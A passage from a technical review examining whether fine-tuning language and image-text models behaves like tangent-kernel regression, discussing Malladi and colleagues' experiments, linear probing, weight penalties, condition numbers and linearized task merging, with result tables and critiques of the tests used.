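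When a task has more than two labels, Malladi and colleagues treat each label's score as a separate output, so the kernel can relate the score for "sports" on one news item to the score for "business" on another. With N training examples and C labels, the kernel matrix has CN rows and CN columns. For AG News, with 64 examples for each of four topics, the matrix is 1,024 by 1,024.

Malladi and colleagues use gradient descent to fit the regression coefficients for the ordinary tangent kernel and the symmetric sign kernel, minimizing a logistic loss plus a penalty on complicated solutions. For the asymmetric sign kernel, they solve a system of linear equations that comes from squared loss.

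When the pretrained model's output is added to the kernel's, their scales may not match, because the pretrained scores can be any size while the target for each label is 0 or 1. Malladi and colleagues multiply the targets by a factor between 10 and 10,000, and use the validation set to choose the factor and the strength of the penalty. A larger factor makes the pretrained output matter less, and one option in the search omits it. Because fine-tuning always starts from the pretrained output, the kernel predictor does not simulate it exactly, though it is a well-tuned alternative.

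### Accuracy with 16, 64 and 512 examples

The table gives the scores with plain gradient descent and prompts. The two columns of scores are for 64 examples per label. A gap is the fine-tuning score minus the kernel score, so a negative gap means the kernel did better. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for MRPC and QQP, where they are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms.

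| Task | Labels | Fine-tuning | Kernel | Gap at 16 | Gap at 64 | Gap at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 5 | 45.8 | 46.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 3.7 |
| MR (film reviews) | 2 | 85.8 | 86.4 | −1.3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 2 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| MPQA (polarity of phrases) | 2 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
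| Subj (subjective or objective) | 2 | 92.9 | 91.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 93.2 | 77.8 | 24.3 | 15.4 | 9.0 |
| AG News (topic) | 4 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 3 | 68.7 | 60.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 3 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| QNLI (text answers question) | 2 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| RTE (entailment) | 2 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
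| MRPC (paraphrase) | 2 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2 | 69.2 | 66.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

With 64 examples per label, the kernel comes within 1.5 points of fine-tuning on six tasks and within 4 points on four more. It falls clearly behind on TREC, SNLI, MNLI and QNLI. The results with Adam and the symmetric sign kernel are similar. The theory of Adam supports the asymmetric sign kernel rather than the symmetric one, but the asymmetric kernel reached only 22.8% on TREC, compared with 82.0% for the symmetric kernel. This may reflect the difficulty of solving an asymmetric regression more than it reflects how Adam behaves.

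Some of the close matches with 16 examples are weak evidence that the two methods behave alike, because their scores can hardly differ when neither has learned much. On RTE both methods scored 60.0, but the pretrained model scored 53.1 without any training, and the scores varied between draws with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

The gap between fine-tuning and kernel regression widens on several tasks as the data increase. On MRPC it grows from 0.5 to 3.6 and then to 8.5 points. Going from 64 to 512 examples per label raises the fine-tuning score there by 6.4 points and the kernel score by only 1.5. The gap on MNLI also grows at each step. This would be expected if fine-tuning learns new features once it has enough data, while the kernel keeps using the similarities computed from the pretrained model. But on TREC the gap narrows from 24.3 points to 9.0, and on AG News and QQP it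 hardly changes.

The number of training steps increases with the amount of data, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. A task with two labels gets 4,096 steps with 64 examples per label and 32,768 steps with 512. Longer training gives the weights more time to move away from their starting values. On 12 of the 14 tasks, the kernel changed more during plain gradient descent with 64 examples per label than with 16.

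### How strict the tests for kernel behavior were

Malladi and colleagues report that the kernel can solve 12 of the 14 tasks and that fine-tuning shows kernel behavior on eight of those 12. The eight are SST-2, SST-5, MR, CR, Subj, RTE, MRPC and QQP. These counts depend on three thresholds:

- The kernel solves a task if it reaches at least 90% of fine-tuning's accuracy.
- The linearization test requires the linearized model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, to recover at least 50% of fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model.
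- The test for fixed features requires the average relative change in kernel entries to be less than 2.0.

The 90% threshold does not account for the model's accuracy before training. On CR, the pretrained model's accuracy was 86.2%, already 91% of fine-tuning's, so it would have passed without any training. The threshold is much harder to meet on tasks where the pretrained model does badly. With Adam and 64 examples per label, the sign kernel reached a similar share of fine-tuning's accuracy on TREC (89%) and MNLI (90%), but its gain over the pretrained model was 84% of fine-tuning's gain on TREC and only 64% on MNLI.

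The count of 12 also depends on a borderline case. On the averages for plain gradient descent with 64 examples, the kernel falls below 90% on TREC (83%), SNLI (85%) and MNLI (88%). If only two tasks failed, MNLI presumably passed, perhaps because Malladi and colleagues judged each random draw separately.

The linearization test measures the share of fine-tuning's improvement that the linearized model reproduces. On SST-2, the pretrained model scored 79.0, the linearized model 88.6 and the fine-tuned model 89.3, so the linearized model recovered 9.6 of the 10.3 points gained, or 93%. On MNLI, the three scores were 48.1, 55.1 and 67.9, so it recovered 7.0 of 19.8 points, or 35%. The next table gives the same calculation for every task, using accuracy for all of them, with Adam and 64 examples per label. Its last two columns show the average relative change in the ordinary tangent kernel after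 plain gradient descent and in the sign kernel after Adam.

| Task | Pretrained | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share recovered | Change, gradient descent | Change, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 104% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| MR | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| MRPC | 41.7 | 64.2 | 73.8 | 70% | 1.41 | 0.60 |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% | 0.97 | 0.77 |
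| Subj | 54.6 | 78.9 | 92.7 | 64% | 1.04 | 0.54 |
| QQP | 42.7 | 61.7 | 72.7 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| RTE | 53.1 | 59.6 | 67.3 | 46% | 1.04 | 0.54 |
| MPQA | 68.2 | 75.6 | 85.0 | 44% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% | 1.62 | 0.59 |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| TREC | 27.4 | 31.2 | 92.6 | 6% | 9.63 | 1.38 |
| AG News | 68.7 | 67.5 | 86.8 | −7% | 1.74 | 1.44 |

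The top eight rows are the tasks with reported kernel behavior. They include RTE, although on these averages the linearized model recovers only 46% on RTE, barely more than on MPQA, which is not one of the eight.

A threshold of 50% is lenient, because a task can pass even if the linear approximation misses up to half of what fine-tuning achieved. On Subj, the linearized model was almost 14 points less accurate than the fine-tuned one, and its score had a standard deviation of 14 points across draws. With a threshold of 90%, only CR, SST-2 and MR would pass. All three are sentiment classification tasks with positive and negative labels, and the pretrained model was already 72% to 86% accurate on them. This fits the theorem about natural tasks, which covers only small corrections to a model that is nearly right.

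The comparison also uses accuracy, which depends only on which label gets the highest score. A linearized model could get every score wrong by a factor of two and still choose the right labels, so even a share close to 100% does not show that the two models' outputs are close.

The test for fixed features is the weakest of the three. For each kernel entry, Malladi and colleagues take the relative distance between its values before and after fine-tuning, and average over pairs of test inputs. An entry that kept its size but changed sign would have a distance of exactly 2. A kernel can therefore pass the test with an average just below 2.0 and have little in common with the kernel computed before fine-tuning.

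With 64 examples, only TREC fails under plain gradient descent, and no task fails with the sign kernel. The sign kernel is also less sensitive by construction, since doubling every gradient would leave it unchanged. An earlier version of the study described distances below 1 as relatively low. By that standard, Subj, RTE and MRPC would also fail under plain gradient descent, and QQP's distance is exactly 1.

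The distances don't separate the two groups of tasks either. MPQA and SNLI have smaller distances than MRPC, although only MRPC counts as kernel behavior. So whether a task counts as kernel behavior nearly always depends on the linearization test. A relative distance can also be misleadingly large when an entry starts close to zero, which may be why TREC's average of 9.63 has a standard deviation of 13.36 across draws.

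### The effect of the prompt

Malladi and colleagues repeated the comparison without prompts, using a new classification layer. With 64 examples per label, the kernel trailed fine-tuning on QQP by 2.8 points with a prompt and 16.4 points without one. The 16.4-point gap is unreliable because the kernel's score without a prompt had a standard deviation of 19.3 points. But the kernel also did worse relative to fine-tuning without a prompt on other tasks, where the results were much less noisy. The gap grew from 0.5 to 7.9 points on SST-2 and from 0.6 to 10.1 on CR, and on MR the kernel went from slightly ahead to 9.8 points behind.

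More data removes most of the prompt's advantage for fine-tuning, but not for the kernel. With 512 examples per label, fine-tuning on MNLI reaches 78.4% with a prompt and 77.8% without, while the kernel reaches 67.4% and 57.6%. On RTE, the kernel trails fine-tuning by 2.1 points with a prompt and 15.2 without. So with enough examples, fine-tuning can learn these tasks starting from a new output layer, apparently by changing features that stay fixed in the kernel.

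The wording of the prompt also matters. Malladi and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on six tasks with 16 examples per label. They usually wrote their prompts by hand. Prompts and label words found by automatic search gave similar results, with the kernel usually within about 2 points of fine-tuning. The third kind, a null prompt, adds only a blank after the text.

| Task | Fine-tuning, written prompt | Kernel, written prompt | Fine-tuning, null prompt | Kernel, null prompt |
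|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| MR | 83.2 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 78.7 |
| CR | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 91.7 |

On these sentiment tasks, fine-tuning does about equally well whether the prompt includes words or only a blank, but the kernel loses 10 points on SST-2 and 6 on MR when the words are removed. Fine-tuning apparently compensates for the missing words by changing the model in ways that a fixed kernel cannot. Malladi and colleagues suggest that using only a blank makes the task unnatural in the sense of their theorem.

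Null prompts do much less damage on the three sentence-pair tasks. The kernel matches fine-tuning on RTE and QQP and is 3.2 points behind on QNLI. However, scores on these tasks were below 60% with null prompts, so neither method had much improvement to lose.

### Where kernel behavior fails

Fine-tuning consistently failed the tests for kernel behavior on TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA. Malladi and colleagues attribute these failures to prompts that do not fit the task, so fine-tuning has to make more than a small correction.

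The explanation fits TREC well. The task's prompt consists of a blank, a colon and then the question, and the model has to fill the blank with a word such as "Human", "Location" or "Number". Few texts look like that, and the pretrained model gets only 27.4% right with six labels to choose from. The results without a prompt also support the explanation. With 64 examples per label, the kernel scores 77.8% on TREC with a prompt and 81.9% without one, although prompts help the kernel on most other tasks. Removing the prompt shrinks the gap to fine-tuning from 15.4 to 4.9 points.

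An earlier version of the study covered 12 tasks and noted that the kernel failed on those with more than two labels. In the larger study, however, the kernel comes close to fine-tuning on SST-5, which has five labels, and AG News, which has four, so having more than two labels is not a general explanation for its failures.

The four tasks MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and RTE are harder to explain. All of them use the same template, which joins two texts with a question mark, a blank and a comma, as in "A man is playing a guitar? ___, a man is making music." The model fills the blank with "Yes" or "No", or with "Maybe" on MNLI and SNLI. RTE and QNLI also have the same label words, and the pretrained model does about equally badly on both, but only RTE counts as showing kernel behavior. This is evidence against blaming the failures on the prompt's awkward English. However, the difference between the two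 tasks may not be real, since the linearized model recovered 46% of the improvement on RTE and 40% on QNLI.

The starting accuracies are a bigger problem for the theory. The pretrained model gets nearly half the answers right on MNLI and SNLI, well above the one third expected from guessing, yet both tasks fail. MRPC and QQP pass, even though the model gets fewer than half right with only two labels to choose from. If kernel behavior depended only on the model's starting accuracy, these results should be reversed. An earlier version of the study called this "a deeper mystery around entailment tasks".

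A score below 50% may be part of the explanation, because a model that scores this low on a two-label task probably leans towards the wrong label. Shifting all its outputs by the same amount could correct the lean and raise accuracy considerably, without teaching the model to distinguish one sentence pair from another. The linearized model can easily reproduce a uniform shift, so such a shift could account for some of the 70% recovered on MRPC and the 63% on QQP. Malladi and colleagues' scores are not detailed enough to check this.

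MPQA uses the same prompt as SST-2, "It was ___.", but places it after short phrases instead of whole reviews, which probably makes the blank harder to fill sensibly. The kernel still reaches 96% of fine-tuning's accuracy with 64 examples per label, so MPQA counts as solved by the kernel, although fine-tuning on it does not show kernel behavior.

AG News is the clearest case of a task that kernel regression can solve but ordinary fine-tuning solves differently. The sign kernel achieved 95% of the improvement that fine-tuning with Adam did, yet the linearized model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, performed slightly worse than the pretrained model. Malladi and colleagues attribute this result to the learning rate rather than the prompt, but they tried only three rates with Adam, from 0.00001 to 0.00005. Fine-tuning at a much smaller rate would directly test their explanation.

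### Standard fine-tuning after linear probing

Without a prompt, the new output layer strongly influences how fine-tuning proceeds. Because this layer starts with random weights, Malladi and colleagues used a common remedy and trained it alone, a stage called linear probing, before training the whole model. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) uses the tangent kernel to explain why this two-stage method works.

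They write the model as f(x) = V h(x) + b, where h(x) is the last layer's activations, V is the weight matrix of the new output layer (the head) and b is its bias. The tangent kernel splits into two parts:

k(x, xᵢ) = P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)

P(x, xᵢ) = (h(x) · h(xᵢ) + 1) I

F(x, xᵢ) = V J(x) J(xᵢ)ᵀ Vᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, with one row per label, and J(x) contains the derivatives of h(x) with respect to all the weights below the head. P describes the effect of training the head and depends only on the pretrained activations, so linear probing leaves it unchanged. F describes the effect of training the layers below the head and depends on V.

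If training stays in the kernel regime, one pass over the data with learning rate η changes the outputs and the activations by

Δf(x) = η Σᵢ [P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)] δᵢ

Δh(x) = η Σᵢ J(x) J(xᵢ)ᵀ Vᵀ δᵢ,

where δᵢ is the correct label (1 for the right class, 0 for the others) minus the model's predicted probabilities. V appears twice in F but only once in the change of the activations. Making the head ten times as large therefore makes F a hundred times as large and the change in the activations ten times as large. For the same change in output through the lower layers, the activations have to move only a tenth as far.

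This argument also requires training to take smaller steps, or to stop sooner because the outputs reach their targets sooner. Otherwise the activations would not move less overall, because a larger head moves them further in a single step when the learning rate and errors are the same. Tomihari and Sato point out that people usually choose a smaller learning rate for fine-tuning after probing. Probing also makes the errors δᵢ smaller, which reduces both changes.

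Linear probing makes the head larger because larger weights make the scores more extreme, which can still lower the cross-entropy loss after the head classifies most examples correctly. The head grows much more during probing than when all the layers train together, because changes to the other layers can't help reduce the loss. On RTE, the head's norm (the overall size of its weights) rose from 0.78 to 31.0 during probing but stayed at 0.78 during ordinary fine-tuning.

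Tomihari and Sato ran their experiments on RoBERTa-base with 13 classification datasets. Their measurements on CB, a small dataset from the SuperGLUE benchmark, allow a rough check of the formula. Probing increased the norm of the head from 0.95 to 24.8, a factor of 26, so F should have grown by a factor of about 680 if the head kept its direction. It grew by a factor of about 520, from 13.9 to 7,250. F's contribution was about 20% as large as the total predicted change in the outputs on the training examples before probing, and accounted for practically all of that change afterward.

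The larger F also gave a better kernel. On the CB test examples, kernel regression reached 79.2% with P alone, 79.8% with the full kernel and a random head, and 86.3% with the full kernel after probing. Evidently, the random head mixes the lower layers' gradients in a way that helps little with the task, while a trained head selects the relevant ones.

Tomihari and Sato tested whether a larger head causes smaller changes in the activations by rescaling the head before fine-tuning. On SST-5, larger heads almost always led to smaller changes, both with and without probing. This is better evidence than comparing fine-tuning with and without probing, because probing also changes the head's direction and the initial errors.

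The result agrees with the general condition that Chizat and colleagues derived, in which large gradients let a model remove its error before the gradients change much. It also explains why distorted features can be harmful. In a model where h(x) is a linear function of the input, fine-tuning changes the activations only for inputs that overlap with the training data. Inputs in completely new directions keep their old activations, but the head that receives them has adapted to the changed ones. Kumar and colleagues proposed this in 2022 to explain why fine-tuning without probing often does worse on unfamiliar data, and Tomihari and Sato derive the central lemma from the kernel formula.

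A larger head can make the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest mismatch between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points after probing and fine-tuning, compared with 53 after fine-tuning alone, though the average mismatch was nearly the same for both methods. Dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on the validation set reduced the largest mismatches to 14 and 26 points, respectively.

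Tomihari and Sato's analysis shows how probing pushes a model toward kernel behavior, but not that the model reaches it. Their formulas assume the kernel regime and cover only one pass over the data, as they acknowledge. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments, every run without a prompt started from a probed head, yet the kernel still often did far worse than fine-tuning, probably because the frozen activations were not good enough. On MNLI, the pretrained model's last layer may not separate the three labels well. The errors would then remain large after probing, and fine-tuning would have to change the activations however large the head is.

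### Evidence from newer models

The tangent kernel requires a lot of computation, which Malladi and colleagues name as an obstacle to extending their study to other models and larger training sets. Later research has often built on their results. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024), for example, substitutes kernel regression for fine-tuning when it estimates how much each training example contributes to a prediction. It justifies this by citing the close match in accuracy, so it relies on the accuracy claim but not the other two.

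More recently, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernel while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on a financial sentiment task. Both are text-generating models about 60 times the size of RoBERTa-base. The kernel's size changed during training, but its cosine similarity to the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. They did not repeat the comparison on the 14 tasks. Cosine similarity treats each kernel matrix as one long list of numbers and ignores overall scale. If every entry in the kernel doubled, its similarity to the starting kernel would still be exactly 1, whereas its distance by Malladi and colleagues' measure would be 1.

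Ignoring the scale is reasonable for some purposes. If every similarity grows by the same factor, plain gradient descent in very small steps learns the same functions in the same order, only faster. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this with an error term. When the cosine similarity is at least 0.99, the error in the direction of training is at most about 14% of the product of the starting kernel's norm and the size of the output errors. Even then, the linearized model at the fine-tuned weights can be wrong, as it was in the two-weight model.

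However, a cosine similarity of 0.99 does not rule out changes that matter for classification. If two kernel entries start at 10 and 11 and end at 11 and 10, their order has reversed, but the cosine similarity is 0.995. When most entries are large and positive, the differences between them have little effect on the measure, yet a classifier uses those differences to tell inputs apart. The 14% bound has the same weakness, because it is relative to the size of the whole kernel. For patterns with small eigenvalues, which kernel regression learns slowly, the error term could be larger than the kernel's own contribution.

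## Experiments that force fine-tuning to stay linear

Malladi and colleagues measured how linear ordinary fine-tuning is. Other researchers have made fine-tuning linear on purpose, either by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights or by training the linearized model instead of the original. If ordinary fine-tuning is already close to linear, neither change should reduce accuracy much. But a small reduction would not prove that ordinary fine-tuning is linear, as the image experiments described earlier showed.

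### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss. This penalty pulls the weights toward their pretrained values θ₀ at each step. They turn it off whenever moving further from θ₀ would still lower the training loss, which keeps the penalty from raising that loss.

Their main theorem bounds the gap between the outputs of the penalized model and those of a linearized model trained for the same time t. It uses three quantities:

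- R is the size of the residual before training.
- L is the most the outputs can change per unit of weight change.
- M is the most the tangent features can change per unit of weight change, so it measures curvature.

For squared loss and gradient descent in very small steps, the gap is at most

b (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ), with b = 2L²R (4MR/λ + 1).

The penalty keeps the weights within a distance 2LR/λ of θ₀. The kernel can change by at most 2LM per unit of distance, so its total change is also limited. This gives the term with M, which shrinks as λ grows. The "+ 1" comes from the penalty's pull toward θ₀, which acts on the penalized model but not on the linearized one.

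L and M only have to hold within some radius r of the pretrained weights. A penalty of at least 2LR/r keeps the weights inside that radius forever, and a weaker one does so for a limited time. A model that starts with large errors therefore needs a stronger penalty, which fits the earlier theory that fine-tuning stays linear when the corrections are small.

The bound grows with training time t, like t² without a penalty and eventually in proportion to t with one, so it never converges to a value for a fully trained model. It also becomes uninformative quite early. Neither model's error ever exceeds R, so the gap between the models cannot exceed 2R, but the bound passes 2R by time 1/λ + 1/L² at the latest. At that point, if the penalty is strong, the linearized model has not finished learning even the pattern it learns fastest, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

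The "+ 1" has an odd consequence. Suppose an exactly linear model has one training input, a kernel value of 4.25 and a residual of 2. Training with λ = 8.5 stops halfway to the target, while the linearized model, trained without a penalty, reaches it. The gap between them is 1 even though the model has no curvature, and a stronger penalty would make it larger.

No one can yet say how large the bound is for a real language model. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimate a constant for RoBERTa, but it measures how much the output differs between two inputs at the same weights, while L and M describe changes in the weights. The researchers also state that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, a narrower claim than their title suggests.

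### What the penalty changed on RoBERTa

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA at eight penalty strengths. They used AdamW and cross-entropy loss, neither of which the theorem covers. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and SST-2 is the film-review task from the earlier experiments. In the table, distance is ‖θ − θ₀‖ and the gap is the size of the difference between the two models' outputs.

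| Penalty λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 79.4% | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
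| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

CoLA accuracy stays near 80% under every penalty except the strongest, which reduces it to 74.6%. Labeling every sentence acceptable scores about 69%, so the strongest penalty removes about half of fine-tuning's gain over that baseline.

Fine-tuning doesn't need to move the weights as far as it normally does. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.5 cuts the distance they move by more than two thirds, and accuracy rises slightly. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggest that equally good solutions exist close to the pretrained weights.

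The evidence that the penalty makes the model more linear is much weaker. On CoLA, the gap falls from 1.47 to 1.06, though not steadily. On SST-2, every penalty from 0.1 to 2 gives a larger gap than no penalty. If the gap came mainly from curvature, it should shrink roughly with the square of the distance. The distance on CoLA falls by a factor of 3.4, so the gap should fall by a factor of about 12, but it falls by a factor of 1.4. On SST-2, the gap should fall by a factor of about 74, but it falls by a factor of 1.6.

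One possible reason is that the linearized model's weights are trained separately, so the gap includes any difference in how far the two models have trained. In the proof, only one of them has a penalty. The linearization claim is about both models at the same weights, and this experiment doesn't isolate that comparison. So the sweep shows that moderate penalties barely hurt performance, but the penalized models may still be far from linear.

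### Condition numbers as a forecast

If fine-tuning is kernel regression, the kernel matrix K should help predict the result before training starts. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues propose using K's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant σ to both. A lower number should mean better performance. The computation is fast because they use only 32 training examples. On Yelp, a large set of customer reviews, computing the kernel took about four minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for fine-tuning.

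The table shows results for LoRA on different parts of RoBERTa-base. Each cell gives the condition number and then the accuracy after ten passes over the data. Queries, keys and values are the three sets of vectors that an attention layer computes from its input, each with its own weight matrix.

| Trained matrices | CoLA | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and value, layer 0 | 11,618; 73.15% | 5,195; 83.48% | 274; 88.20% | 179; 89.56% |
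| Query and value, layers 0 and 11 | 9,490; 73.15% | 6,413; 82.79% | 4,167; 88.24% | 5,899; 89.50% |
| Query and value, layers 0, 5 and 11 | 7,503; 73.44% | 6,792; 82.68% | 1,336; 88.21% | 1,277; 89.49% |
| Key, layers 0, 5 and 11 | 2,320; 73.25% | 451; 83.60% | 39; 88.23% | 9.6; 89.49% |

On Yelp and IMDb, large differences in condition number come with almost no difference in accuracy. Condition numbers of 39 and 4,167 on Yelp go with accuracies of 88.23% and 88.24%. On the IMDb film reviews, the condition numbers differ by a factor of about 600 and the accuracies by 0.07 points. SST-2 is the only dataset on which the choice of matrices changed accuracy by more than half a point, and there the condition number ranks all four choices in the correct order of accuracy.

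Rahimi Afzal and colleagues reply that only similar parameter sets should be compared. Changing the number or type of trained matrices changes the model's effective complexity, so σ should change too, but they kept it fixed. They therefore compare datasets within each row. In three of the four rows, a lower condition number always goes with higher accuracy. In the fourth row, for layers 0 and 11, only Yelp and IMDb are in the wrong order.

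But under this reply, the condition number is only useful for comparisons within rows, which show which dataset is easier. Someone with a task to solve wants to know which matrices to train. With four datasets, many other properties could also produce the same ranking. For example, judging grammar is harder for RoBERTa than judging a film review, regardless of the kernel. In a further test on OPT-125M, a small text-generating model, IMDb had a lower condition number than Yelp (210 against 310) but much lower accuracy (70.0% against 82.1%).

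The theory behind the forecast also gives no reason to expect a higher training error when the condition number is high. It bounds the training error from above using the smallest eigenvalue and from below using the largest. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue is almost always close to zero, which makes the upper bound trivial and leaves the condition number tracking the largest eigenvalue. The lower bound falls as the largest eigenvalue grows, so a high condition number allows a lower training error.

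### Linearizing a model after training or before it

Replacing the model with its linearization is stricter than adding a penalty, because it removes curvature altogether. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* does this with CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts that name the possible labels, so it needs no new output layer. The experiments cover three model sizes and eight image tasks, including recognition of car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits.

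The study compares the two kinds of linearized model described earlier, one that takes its weights from ordinary fine-tuning and one trained in linearized form from the start.

The study plots single-task accuracies without listing them, but its results for merged models allow rough estimates. A merged model's weights are the pretrained weights plus a scaled sum of task vectors, where a task vector is a model's fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights. The study reports each merged model's accuracy and the share of single-task accuracy it keeps. Dividing the merged model's accuracy by that share gives approximately the single-task accuracy.

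| Model and method | Single task (estimated) | Eight tasks merged | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Smallest CLIP, linearized afterward | 70% | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| Smallest CLIP, trained linearized | 90% | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| Largest CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| Largest CLIP, linearized afterward | 84% | 75.2% | 90.0% |
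| Largest CLIP, trained linearized | 95% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

Linearizing the model after ordinary fine-tuning lowers its score by about 24 points for the smallest model and 12 for the largest. If ordinary fine-tuning were linear, this would not lower the score, so curvature must contribute a good deal to the result. Training the linearized model directly scores only about 4 points below ordinary fine-tuning for the smallest model and 1 point below for the largest. Even these losses may be partly avoidable, because the researchers reused the ordinary model's learning rate without searching for a better one.

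Before fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 48.4% on average and the largest scored 64.4%. By these estimates, linearizing the models after fine-tuning preserves a little under half of the improvement on the smallest model and about 60% on the largest. The smallest model would narrowly fail Malladi and colleagues' 50% test, and the largest would pass.

The study attributes the smaller loss in large models to their having more parameters, so that each one has to change less. This may be right, but the largest model also starts with fewer errors to correct, which would produce the same result here.

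Linearized fine-tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on an image model pretrained on ImageNet labels, which needs a new random output layer for each task. After merging, the linearized version reached 41.8%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, because it had learned the individual tasks less well. Malladi and colleagues' theory also suggests that linear training works worse without a meaningful starting output.

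### Why linearized models combine better

With CLIP, a linearized model is slightly worse at each task but better after merging. For a linearized model g, adding two task vectors τ₁ and τ₂ gives

g(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) + φ(x) · τ₁ + φ(x) · τ₂.

On an input x from the first task, the second task's vector changes the model's output by exactly φ(x) · τ₂. Under plain gradient descent, this interference is a weighted sum of the kernel similarities between x and the second task's training inputs. If the kernel similarity between street signs and satellite photographs is zero, neither task's vector changes the model's output on the other task.

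An ordinary model's output also has terms in which the two changes multiply. In the two-weight model abx with a = 2 and b = 0.5, suppose one task raises a by 1 and another raises b by 0.5. At x = 1, the first change alone raises the output from 1 to 1.5, and the second alone raises it from 1 to 2. If these effects added, the two changes together would give 2.5, but the model gives 3. The extra 0.5 is the product of the two changes, and neither task trained the model to produce it.

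Ideally, each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs, a property that *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* calls weight disentanglement. The paper measures failures by how often the merged model's prediction on an input differs from that of the model fine-tuned for that input's task. Ordinary CLIP models have few such mismatches near the pretrained weights and more further away, while linearized models have few over a larger region.

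The distance matters a great deal in practice. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) merged the same eight image tasks. With the best scaling factor, the smallest CLIP model reached 73.5% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 78.8% after linearized training. When they added the task vectors at full length, the linearized model still reached 76.7%, but the ordinary one fell to 32.0%, well below its accuracy before any fine-tuning.

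Linearity alone isn't enough to keep merged tasks separate, though. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* repeats the experiment from random weights. The small linearized model averaged 27.8% accuracy on the tasks when trained on each separately, but only 3.8% after merging, which is no better than an untrained network. The separation between tasks must therefore come from pretraining. In a pretrained CLIP model, the kernel patterns used for a task were concentrated on that task's own images, much more so than in a random network.

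Linearity also does not fully explain why merging works for ordinary models. Linearizing them after fine-tuning reduces the smallest merged model's accuracy from 71.4% to 57.1%, which would not happen if only the linear part of their task vectors mattered.

### Results for language models

The main results are for image-text models, and language models might behave differently. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tests one language model, T5-Base. After fine-tuning on film reviews and on question answering, T5-Base also has a region around its pretrained weights where the two tasks interfere little. The paper does not report whether linearized training improves merging for T5.

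Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary fine-tuning with linearized training in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*. They used Flan-T5-base, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and merged models fine-tuned on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. The average score after merging was 73.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 77.8% with linearized training. Linearized training did better on five tasks and worse on judging grammaticality (CoLA) and rating sentence similarity. Flan-T5's instruction training had already covered GLUE tasks, so it may have left little for fine-tuning to correct. The results also come from a single random seed.

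They also measured the cost. Linearized training took 41 minutes instead of 18 and used about twice the memory.

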